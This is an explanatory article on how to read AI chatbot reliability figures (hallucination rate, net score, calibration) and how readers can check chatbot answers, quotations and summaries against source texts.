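The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to answer correctly. Its denominator leaves out correct answers, so it does not measure how often the model's answers are wrong overall. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* covered that model's hallucination rate of 91% on this benchmark. A reader who saw only that number might conclude that nine out of ten of the model's answers were false, yet Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score in the news audit, with 95.6% of its answers correct.

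The net score adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for abstaining. If a model has a probability $q$ of being right, guessing earns it $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ points on average, which is more than zero only when $q$ is above one half. To maximize its net score, a model should therefore answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and abstain otherwise. That rule may be sensible when a wrong answer does little harm, but someone asking about a drug dose would want a stricter one.

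### The launch results of November 2025

Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested had a net score above zero. The table shows four of the 36. The hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The shares of wrong answers, and all the net scores except Claude 4.1 Opus's, can be calculated from the first two columns.

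| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 guessed more often when it lacked the answer, so its net score was about ten points lower.

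A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but it abstained on most of the rest, so its hallucination rate was about a third of GPT-5's. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth out of the 36 models, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

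Despite Haiku's low rate, the answers it gave were no more trustworthy than GPT-5's. Ignoring partial answers, Haiku was right in 16 of every 38 answers it gave, or 42%, and GPT-5 in 39 of every 88, or 44%. Haiku users would have seen far fewer wrong answers in total, but any one answer was about as likely to be wrong from either model. None of the three measures directly reports the share of given answers that are wrong, which a reader needs to judge how likely an answer is to be wrong.

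### One set of results, four error figures

A later result on the same version of the benchmark shows how far apart the possible headlines are. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had attempted 93.4% of the questions and answered 67.2% correctly, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. From these numbers one can work out the rest. The model failed to answer 32.8% of the questions correctly, and 72.6% of 32.8% is 23.8%, so it was wrong on 23.8% of all questions. It gave partial answers to about 2.4% and abstained on 6.6%. All of the following are then true:

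- It was wrong on 24% of the questions.
- It was wrong in 25% of the answers it attempted.
- It failed to give a fully correct answer 33% of the time.
- It had a hallucination rate of 73%.

The same announcement compares Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, which had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%. The hallucination rate rose by nine points, but the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by less than two points, from 22.0%. Accuracy rose by the same amount as the share of wrong answers, and the two models' net scores were level.

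The hallucination rate can rise even when a model makes no new errors. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25. Its hallucination rate is 25 out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 50%. If its successor correctly answers 20 of the questions on which the first model abstained, and its other responses are the same, the rate rises to 25 out of 30, or 83%, even though the second model is more useful.

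### The current results

Artificial Analysis replaced the original benchmark with version 1.1 in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. Its hallucination rate isn't among the three lowest, but the other two figures are enough to estimate it. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so

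$$\text{wrong} = 79 - 67 = 12\%$$

The model failed to give a fully correct answer to the remaining 21% of the questions, and therefore

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{12}{21} \approx 57\%$$

Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%. A journalist could report that this model hallucinates 57% of the time, although it was wrong on only about one question in eight. Of the questions it answered either correctly or wrongly, it got about 13% wrong.

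Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. When it can't answer correctly, it almost always abstains or gives a partial answer. It therefore answers at most 4% of all questions wrong, a third of the figure for Fable 5.2. But it answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. The three highest net scores all belong to Fable 5.2 at different effort settings, and the lowest of these is 64. Carbon's net score is no higher than that, so with a 4% hallucination rate, its accuracy can be at most about 66%.

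Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose, for illustration, that Carbon's accuracy were 60%. It would be wrong on 1.6% of the questions and have a net score of about 58, well below Fable's 67. But if a wrong answer did twice as much harm as a right one did good, Fable would score $79 - 2 \times 12 = 55$ and Carbon $60 - 2 \times 1.6 \approx 57$. The model that abstains may therefore be better for someone who can't check its answers, though people who check every answer anyway may prefer the one that answers more questions.

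LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, but with about 1.7 billion parameters it is tiny by current standards. Artificial Analysis has generally found that larger models answer more factual questions correctly, so this one is unlikely to be a good source of obscure facts. Its hallucination rate is low mostly because it readily declines to answer.

These figures also come from models that were explicitly told to abstain when unsure. Ordinary users seldom give that instruction, so they may see more guesses than on the benchmark. But they may also see fewer errors, because they can turn on search and most of their questions are easier.

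### Why the two versions don't compare

Fable 5.1 had a net score of about 43 on the original version, and Fable 5.2 has 67 on version 1.1. The difference of about 24 points doesn't measure how much the model improved, because the questions changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as before, and scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The company removed questions that no longer separated the models, along with 600 that it had published. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or contained errors.

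Removing easy questions lowers scores even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 10. Its accuracy is 70% and its net score is 50. If the testers remove 30 questions that every model answers correctly, the model gets 40 of the remaining 70 right, so its accuracy falls to 57% and its net score to 29. Its hallucination rate stays at 67% because that rate excludes questions the model answers correctly, though the new and corrected questions could change it.

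Most models scored lower on version 1.1. Fable 5.2's much higher score on this harder test therefore probably reflects a real improvement over Fable 5.1, but the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how large that improvement is.

A model's name may also not fully describe what the company tested. Fable 5.2's results carry the label "default fallback". In the September test of Fable 5.1, the label meant that requests flagged for safety reasons went to a different Claude model, which produced about 4% of the text across the company's whole set of tests. Accuracy also varies with the effort setting; Fable 5.2's is 79% at the maximum setting and 77% two steps lower. A free chatbot may use a lower setting or a different model.

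### Why published figures disagree

The EBU study and AA-Omniscience both concern factual reliability, but they differ in nearly every respect that affects the result.

| | EBU study | AA-Omniscience v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30 common searches about the news | 3,000 specialist questions |
| Search | On | Off |
| What counts against the chatbot | A significant issue with facts, sources, opinion, slant or context | A wrong answer |
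| Abstentions | Left out | Neutral in the net score, lower the hallucination rate |
| Judges | Journalists | A language model |
| Versions tested | Free chatbots of May and June 2025 | Current models at stated settings |

The finding that 45% of answers have a significant issue is compatible with a score of 90% elsewhere, because the studies marked different things. The news audit marked only the option a chatbot chose, ignoring the links and tone of its reply, and accuracy fell when the researchers removed the options. The EBU's journalists read whole answers, and a single serious error was enough to mark one down. If an answer had ten statements and each were right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would be right $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%, of the time. This is close to the 81% of answers whose facts the journalists found accurate or only slightly wrong. The match doesn't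 establish the actual accuracy per statement, but the calculation shows that the same chatbot can score high on short questions and noticeably lower on full answers.

Checks on individual facts can also miss failures of context and judgement. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes such a failure, in which chatbots got facts right but subtly lent legitimacy to conspiracy theories and harmful narratives. For example, an answer about an election could state the vote count correctly and then present a baseless allegation of fraud as one of two reasonable views. A test that checked only the vote count would score that answer as correct.

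### Figures for professional subjects

For a question about tax or a mortgage, an accuracy figure from that field is a better guide than an overall score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that models scored 60–90% on evaluations in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Within a single evaluation, as little as 3 percentage points separated the top 15 models. The subject and type of task may therefore matter more than which of the leading chatbots a reader chooses.

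The ranking can also differ by field. In the AA-Omniscience launch results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 led in business; and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. By that measure, the best model overall was therefore not the best choice for a medical question.

But a score from the right field may still measure performance on the wrong task. Lenders process mortgages with the applicant's documents in front of them. A borrower who asks whether to fix their interest rate for two years or five needs advice that depends on their income, their plans and the fees for leaving early, and may not mention any of these. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, people using chatbots did much worse than the chatbots alone, partly because they left out relevant details. A council that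 wanted to know whether residents could rely on a chatbot for questions about housing benefit would learn more from testing it on residents' own questions and checking its answers against the current local rules than from a legal reasoning score.

### How quickly the figures go out of date

The EBU's figure for ChatGPT was already out of date when the EBU published it on 21 October 2025. The broadcasters had collected the answers from GPT-4o in May and June, and by 16 October the free version of ChatGPT had moved to a basic form of GPT-5. Gemini's free version still ran on the same model, 2.5 Flash, so its figures had aged less. News reports continued to quote the study's 45% figure long afterwards. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated it in July 2026 and gave the study's publication date, but not the date of the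 answers, which were by then more than a year old.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, in December 2024. In the BBC's own samples, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. Some of that drop may be due to changes in the test. The second round had fewer questions on fast-moving stories, which should have made it easier, but it replaced the paid versions of three of the four chatbots with free ones. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance with samples of 362 and 237 answers.

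Scores on AA-Omniscience have changed faster. The highest net score at its launch in November 2025 was 4.8. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* soon reported a score of 13. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 40, seven points above the previous leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The accuracy and hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis published for Fable 5 in September work out to a net score of about 43, so even the same model's score had changed within three months. A month later, the company replaced the benchmark's questions.

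Newer models aren't better on every measure. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor's net score by 7 points, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The EBU report also cites NewsGuard, a company that monitors false information online, which found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions about the news in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same period, they repeated false claims more often. NewsGuard attributes this partly to the arrival of web search, which let chatbots answer questions on subjects where they had previously declined.

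## Testing whether an answer goes beyond a common summary

A chatbot's answer about a book, a paper or an event can agree with every available summary and still be wrong about the details. Thousands of pages mention that Scotland's Tay Bridge collapsed in a storm in 1879 and that everyone on the train crossing it died, but far fewer record what a particular witness told the inquiry. A publisher's description of a book appears on booksellers' sites, in library catalogues and in reviews, while the argument of its seventh chapter may appear only in the book itself. Training text therefore repeats the gist many times but may contain a given detail once or not at all, so the result about one-off facts gives reason to expect errors in the details. For example, GPT-4o got the outline of the Hackergame contest right but invented challenges.

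A model can also guess the gist of a book from its title. Most people could guess from the title alone that a history of the herring trade deals with fishing fleets, salting and the decline of stocks, and they would probably be right, but they could not name the Yarmouth merchant whose letters open the third chapter.

### What a match is worth

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a model does or doesn't know a certain book, where knowing it means being able to give most of its details correctly. A model that knows the book describes its gist in agreement with a good summary 98% of the time. A model that doesn't know it still manages this 90% of the time, because it has the publisher's description and a few reviews to go on. If the answer matches the summary, the probability that the model knows the book is

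$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.5}{0.98 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.5} \approx 52\%$$

Now suppose the reader asks for a detail that is hard to guess. A model that knows the book gets it right 80% of the time, and one that doesn't gets it right 5% of the time. After a correct answer, the probability is

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.5}{0.80 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5} \approx 94\%$$

The same figures give the probability that the model will get the next detail right, assuming that detail is equally hard and the model's successes on different details are otherwise unrelated.

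| Result of the check | Model knows the book | Next detail is right |
|---|---|---|
| No check yet | 50% | 43% |
| Gist matches the summary | 52% | 44% |
| Gist contradicts the summary | 17% | 18% |
| Detail is right | 94% | 76% |
| Detail is wrong | 17% | 18% |

An answer that contradicts the summary is much more informative than one that matches it. A contradiction means that the model is unlikely to have learned the book's contents and that the answer is probably wrong, since the summary is probably correct. A match provides almost no evidence about the many details that the summary leaves out.

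In this example, even after a correct detail, the next one is wrong about a quarter of the time. A reader who plans to repeat a figure has to check that figure, even if the model got others right.

More questions about the gist add little, because a model that has the publisher's description can answer five as easily as one. Easy details don't help much either. On a yes-or-no question, a model that doesn't know the book is right half the time, so a correct answer raises the probability that it knows the book only to 62%. So many pages quote the opening words of *Moby-Dick* that knowing them is little better as evidence than knowing the gist. Novels that schools assign are even harder to test with, because study guides summarize them chapter by chapter.

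The starting probability matters too. If the book is obscure and the reader starts at 10%, a matching gist raises the probability to 11% and a correct detail raises it to 64%, so one detail isn't enough.

### From the gist to the details

The reader first asks the model for the gist of a work, then for its structure, and then for details that no summary contains, such as a figure, a short quotation, a minor name and a limitation that the author states. The reader checks the answers against the text, then starts a new conversation and asks a final question that includes one invented detail.

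It's best to choose the details from the text and write down the correct answers beforehand, even for a book the reader remembers well. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment by Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno in which people watched a short video and then read an AI summary of it. When a detail in the summary was wrong, their memory of the video shifted to match it.

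*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025, *Royal Society Open Science*) shows how the questions work. It compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts.

| Level | Question | Answer in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Gist | What did the study find? | Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the original texts |
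| Structure | What did the researchers compare the summaries with? | The original texts and, for 100 medical articles, summaries by experts |
| Minor name | Which publication supplied the experts' summaries? | *NEJM Journal Watch* |
| Figure | How many of the 100 medical abstracts already had a broad conclusion? | 20 |
| Quotation | What did the accuracy prompt tell the models not to do? | "introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing" |
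| Limitation | What do the researchers say about their choice of prompts? | They tested only three |
| Invented particular | How often did Gemini overgeneralize? | They did not test Gemini |

To catch a chatbot that has used only the abstract, a reader can also ask how often DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized when the prompt told them to avoid inaccuracies. The correct answer, from the article's tables, is 60–73%. A chatbot that relies on the abstract may answer 26–73%, because the abstract gives that range for the three models in the same sentence that mentions prompting for accuracy. The 26% is DeepSeek's result for a plain request.

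Readers should run the test with search set the way they normally use it. The questions test the model's memory if search is off, but if it is on, they test whether the chatbot found the full text, which it may not have done if the publisher charges for access. An answer that closely matches the abstract doesn't show that the chatbot found the full text. Lyu and Ke (2025) found in *Not too long do read* that models' one-line summaries of biomedical papers stayed closer to the original wording than researchers' own summaries did.

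The invented detail is a false premise, and chatbots in the news audit often failed to point out false premises. If a chatbot accepts the detail and describes Gemini's results, it is making things up to fill gaps, and its other details need checking one by one. A reply that the study didn't include Gemini is more reassuring, but some models reject anything unfamiliar, so it helps to also ask about a real detail that is equally obscure. A chatbot that denies both details has shown only that it is cautious. The new conversation matters because a model generates each reply from everything already in the conversation, so an invented detail could turn up again in later answers.

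A reader who can't get the text can still do the first steps and the last one, but the details will remain unverified, even if the same chatbot confirms them.

### Invented numbers, dates and quotations

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) recounts asking Claude in April 2026 to summarize a paper that Illingworth had written with Kirsten Jack. According to the summary, poetry boosts memory by 27%. The researchers hadn't studied memory, and the figure appears nowhere in the paper. Their paper was a qualitative study of poems about environmental change that people wrote in workshops at two community groups, one in Manchester for people with mental health needs and one in Bristol for refugees and people seeking asylum. The summary also gave the paper's year as 2019, but it came out in 2018.

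The paper's title describes "using poetry to talk to underserved audiences about environmental change", so a reader who looked it up would have had reason to doubt the memory claim. The wrong year is harder to catch because it is plausible and fits any summary that doesn't mention the date.

Illingworth noticed both errors only because the paper was his own, and he remarks that a figure such as 27% makes a sentence feel checked. That impression is often right when a person wrote the sentence. People who only vaguely remember a study tend to write "about a quarter", so "27%" usually means that the writer measured the figure or copied it from someone who did. A model can produce a precise figure as easily as a vague one, because a percentage is a likely continuation after "boosts memory by", just as a date is after "was born on".

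Quotation marks create a similar impression, because readers assume that somebody copied the words. In May 2026 the American filmmaker Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects the idea of truth. Days later, the *New York Times* asked him about several suspicious quotations, and he confirmed that AI tools had hallucinated them. He had used ChatGPT and Claude while researching, writing and editing the book.

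The quotations had different kinds of errors. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that a quotation attributed to her misrepresented her views on emotion. The book attributed another quotation to Meredith Broussard's *Artificial Unintelligence*, but it came from an interview with her. A quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre included several invented words, though he said that it did not misrepresent his views. Comparing the quotations with a summary of each person's opinions might have exposed the error in Barrett's, but it could not have exposed the invented words in McIntyre's or the wrong source for Broussard's.

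Rosenbaum had marked the information that came from AI in his notes and sent those claims to a fact-checker. Kyle Orland of Ars Technica pointed out that fact-checkers usually assume writers copy direct quotations word for word. That assumption fails when a chatbot supplied the quotation. A quicker check is to search the source for five or six distinctive words in a row. If nothing comes up, a shorter run is worth trying, because editions and translations differ. A match also shows where the words come from and their context.

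Illingworth suggests asking the chatbot to quote the exact sentence that supports each claim, but warns that it can invent that sentence too. The request is still useful because an exact sentence is easy to search for. Chatbots also invent whole references, which need separate checks.

### Claims broader than the source

An invented finding has no basis in the source, while an overclaim goes further than a real finding supports. Searching the paper for a figure from the answer, such as "27%", exposes an invention, but an overclaim can pass that search because its number is often correct. To catch an overclaim, the reader has to find the passage and check it against the answer for whom the researchers studied and for how long, what alternative they used for comparison, and how certain they were.

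Illingworth writes that invented references have "pretty much stopped happening" to him and that he now sees overclaims instead. For example, a summary may present a correlation as a cause, or turn a limitation the researchers raised into a key finding. That is one person's experience, but several studies have measured overclaiming.

In one example from Peters and Chin-Yee, a trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's output described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the condition. This doesn't contradict the trial's main result, but it omits the dose, the placebo, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it adds the claim that the drug is safe.

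Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it did at least one of three things. It could describe a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), state a result in the present tense, or recommend an action. They then compared each model's summaries with the originals. Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20% contained a broad conclusion. The corresponding shares for four of the newer models were:

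| Share of summaries with a broad conclusion | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The instruction to avoid inaccuracies made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have backfired, as when people try not to think of something, but they haven't tested this. Reducing the randomness of the output helped. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at the lowest setting than at a typical one, but most chatbot websites don't let users change it.

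The study's own headline results lose detail when shortened. Its abstract describes the models' summaries of medical articles as "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain broad generalizations, but the underlying figure, 4.85, is an odds ratio. If 20% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, that ratio would mean about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times the experts' share. Readers may also come across the finding that Claude models stayed close to the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 40%, twice that of the abstracts, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

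A broad conclusion can still be true. In one of the study's examples, the statement that coffee "did not result in" more early heartbeats became the statement that it "does not significantly increase" them, which few readers would find misleading. Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that how far a claim may reasonably extend depends on the text's purpose and audience, and that researchers themselves go beyond their abstracts when they discuss their results. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified. Their percentages therefore measure how often wording became broader, and the share of summaries that would mislead someone is probably smaller, though the dulaglutide example shows that some would. The models also date from March 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots.

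### Correlations that become causes

Changing a correlation into a cause is more clearly an error. *Narrative License*, a page by a University of Pennsylvania research group that studies such changes, gives an invented pair of sentences. In the careful version, heavier social media users in a sample of 80 undergraduates had slightly higher anxiety scores. In the loose version, social media use causes anxiety and explains the rise in mental health disorders among young people.

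Isch and Jennings (2026) measured this kind of overclaim, which they call causal overreach, in a paper for the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They tested six models on 100 peer-reviewed articles and, as Illingworth reports, found that adding guardrails to the prompt can reduce causal overreach. The Pennsylvania group also found that models can describe the same paper differently depending on the user's attitudes and beliefs. It is therefore safer to ask "What did this study find about social media and anxiety?" than "Summarize this study showing that social media causes anxiety."

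A larger study by Isch, Dörr and colleagues appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They took abstracts of studies that had measured people at a single point in time, which can't by itself establish a cause, and rewrote them without any causal wording. According to the news site Silicon Canals, 89.8% of GPT-4.1's summaries of the rewritten abstracts still made causal claims. People with university degrees also made causal claims in 49.6% of their summaries of the same rewritten abstracts. The researchers caution against using these figures to rank people and models.

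They also gave 100 articles each to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When asked for plain language at the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old, or for the real-world significance of the findings, the models made unhedged causal claims at a higher rate than in the abstracts. Asking explicitly for caution lowered the rate in every model except GPT-4.1, to an average of 5.0%. The accuracy prompt in 2025 had a harmful effect, but it was a different instruction, tested on different models and with different errors counted. Naming the particular error to avoid may work better than a general request for accuracy. A user could ask, for instance, whether the researchers ran an experiment or only observed a correlation, and who took part.

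*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) tested four models in 480 trials and found that their answers were less cautious about causes when questions moved from an academic setting to practical advice. It defines a cautious answer as one that acknowledges that the evidence can't establish a cause, gives a specific reason, such as the lack of a control group, and proposes a study that could settle the question. A reader can look for the same elements before acting on a claim like "people who do this live longer".

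### When the chatbot has the text

Attaching the book chapter or paper to the question gives the model details that its training may have left out. This reduces the need to guess but doesn't prevent overclaiming, which Peters and Chin-Yee found in experiments where every model had the text it was summarizing.

People who checked five finished papers by AI systems by hand found a similar difference in accuracy between numbers and claims. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that writes and checks research papers. In two of its papers, people checked 260 numbers and found no errors, but they found errors in three of 86 claims. The typical error was a sentence that read like a fair summary but covered more methods or settings than the study had tested. Five papers are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that someone who checks only the numbers in an AI-written account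 will miss the errors most likely to remain.

Giving a model the full article instead of the abstract doesn't necessarily make its summary more careful. Isch, Dörr and colleagues tested both, and according to Silicon Canals, they found no evidence of a difference in causal wording, whatever the model or prompt. They measured only causal wording, so the full text may still have helped with figures and names.

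Models can also omit the main point of material they are given. Sim and colleagues asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries of two 25-second animated clips in which a car hits a pedestrian. SmarterArticles reports that 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention the collision. Models may handle video less well than text, so the result is weak evidence of how often a chatbot would miss the main event in a news article. But it does show that a summary can describe a junction, a red car and a person crossing in a way that sounds accurate and still omit the collision. A reader who checked only the statements in the summary might find nothing wrong.

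### When the summary is the one that overstates

Comparing an answer with a paper's abstract works only if the abstract is sound. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an open model from OpenAI rate how strongly different parts of each article stated its main claim. Except in the social sciences and humanities, articles tended to state this claim more strongly in their abstracts and conclusions than in the discussion, where researchers usually weigh their results. The ratings came from a single model, so they are better evidence that this tendency exists than of how large it is.

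Isch, Dörr and colleagues used language models to classify 194,631 social science articles that used data from a single point in time, and found causal language in the title or abstract of 46%. They add in their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), that models' summaries can introduce causal claims where the articles described only associations. An overstated causal claim in a chatbot's answer may therefore come from the researchers, the model or both.

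A chatbot that is more cautious than the abstract may therefore be right. Studies of American nurses linked oestrogen therapy after the menopause to a lower risk of heart disease, but later randomized trials found the opposite, with benefits limited to younger women. An answer that called the early result an association would have been less emphatic than many summaries of the time and closer to what the data could support. For claims like this, it is better to compare the answer with the paper's methods and limitations sections than with its abstract.

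## What a confident or hesitant answer tells you

Readers often have no text to check an answer against, so they go by how sure the chatbot sounds. Asked when a local museum opened, a chatbot might show how confident it is through its wording ("It opened in 1887" or "I think it was around 1887"), by stating a probability ("1887, and I'm 70% sure"), or by declining to answer. Some of these signals are better guides than others to whether the answer is right.

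### Tone

A firm tone is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because models use it for invented facts as well as real ones. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users on its help page that "Confidence isn't reliability".

A hedge such as "I think" or "it is likely" could be more informative if the model uses it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*. Each model answered the same questions several times. They counted a model as internally confident in a sentence if its other answers rarely contradicted it, then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given phrase. Within one set of questions, a phrase's average differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by 8–16 percentage points, depending on the model. On a different set, the difference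 was 12–29 points.

Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from one set to another, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. The presence of a hedge is therefore worth noticing, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" may mean little. The prompts also asked the models to hedge when uncertain, and a chatbot without that instruction may state a guess without hedging.

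### Calibration

A number is easier to check than a phrase. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To test this, a reader can group answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group are right. Suppose a chatbot gives 40 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Result |
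|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% | Overconfident by 15 points |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | Calibrated |

Researchers often summarize such a table as an expected calibration error, which is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

$$\frac{20}{40} \times 15 + \frac{20}{40} \times 0 = 7.5 \text{ points}$$

Twenty answers per group is a small sample. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time in the long run would get 15 or fewer out of 20 about 4% of the time, so this chatbot is probably overconfident, but not certainly.

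A model's stated confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help you tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Researchers use the term discrimination for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of it is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

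The chatbot in the table gave 27 right answers and 13 wrong ones, which make 351 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 120 pairs and the same confidence in 171. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (120 + 85.5) / 351, or about 0.59. The chatbot's 90% answers are only slightly more likely to be right than its 60% answers.

### How accurate stated confidence is

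*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%.

The gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy depended on how hard the question was. In one set of questions, the models guessed the age at which an American man or woman of a given age would die, and gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probabilities came from official life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, their confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the margin widened, but by less than the real probability did. If the same is true of other subjects,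 an answer given as "85% sure" is less likely to be correct when it is about a minor painter than when it is about a famous treaty.

On this task, stated confidence correlated much more strongly with the real probability for the five models marketed as reasoning models (0.94) than for the other six (0.48). The life tables may have been in the reasoning models' training data, though, and it is unusually easy to tell how hard a question about someone's lifespan is.

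*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later test, found large differences even among newer models. It gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including one that asks for the fifth word of a chapter in a *Harry Potter* novel. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence each time would score about 0.19.

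Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating their true chance of being right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, about what a model would get by claiming 90% confidence on every question and being right on 55% of them. Flash-Lite was among the newest models in the test, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone, and one volunteer is weak evidence of how models compare with people.

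Stated confidence is least dependable on very hard questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, chosen partly because earlier models failed them. When it first appeared, every model tested had a calibration error above 80% and an accuracy below 10%. Nine of the ten highest-ranked models on the current leaderboard have published calibration errors, ranging from 20% to 57%. The top model answers 54.8% correctly with a calibration error of 39%, while the second answers 46.5% correctly with a calibration error of 20%. A reader who relies on stated probabilities might be better off with the second.

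### Telling a chatbot when to answer

A user can specify in the prompt how sure the chatbot should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $L$ points, and an abstention scores 0. If the probability of being right is $p$, answering earns $p - L(1-p)$ points on average. This is more than zero only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

In a pub quiz a wrong answer costs nothing, so $L$ is 0 and any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, as in the net score, while a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Someone who would be stranded by the wrong time for the last train might choose 9. For a penalty of 3, the instruction could read:

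> Answer only if you are more than 75% sure. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and "I don't know" scores 0. If you answer, give the probability that you are right.

Kalai and colleagues tested similar instructions on four models with SimpleQA questions. When each wrong answer lost one point, all four models scored higher if the prompt stated the scoring rule. Grok 4's average rose from 0.02 points per question to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The models nearly always declined to answer more often at higher thresholds, but they were still overconfident when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points.

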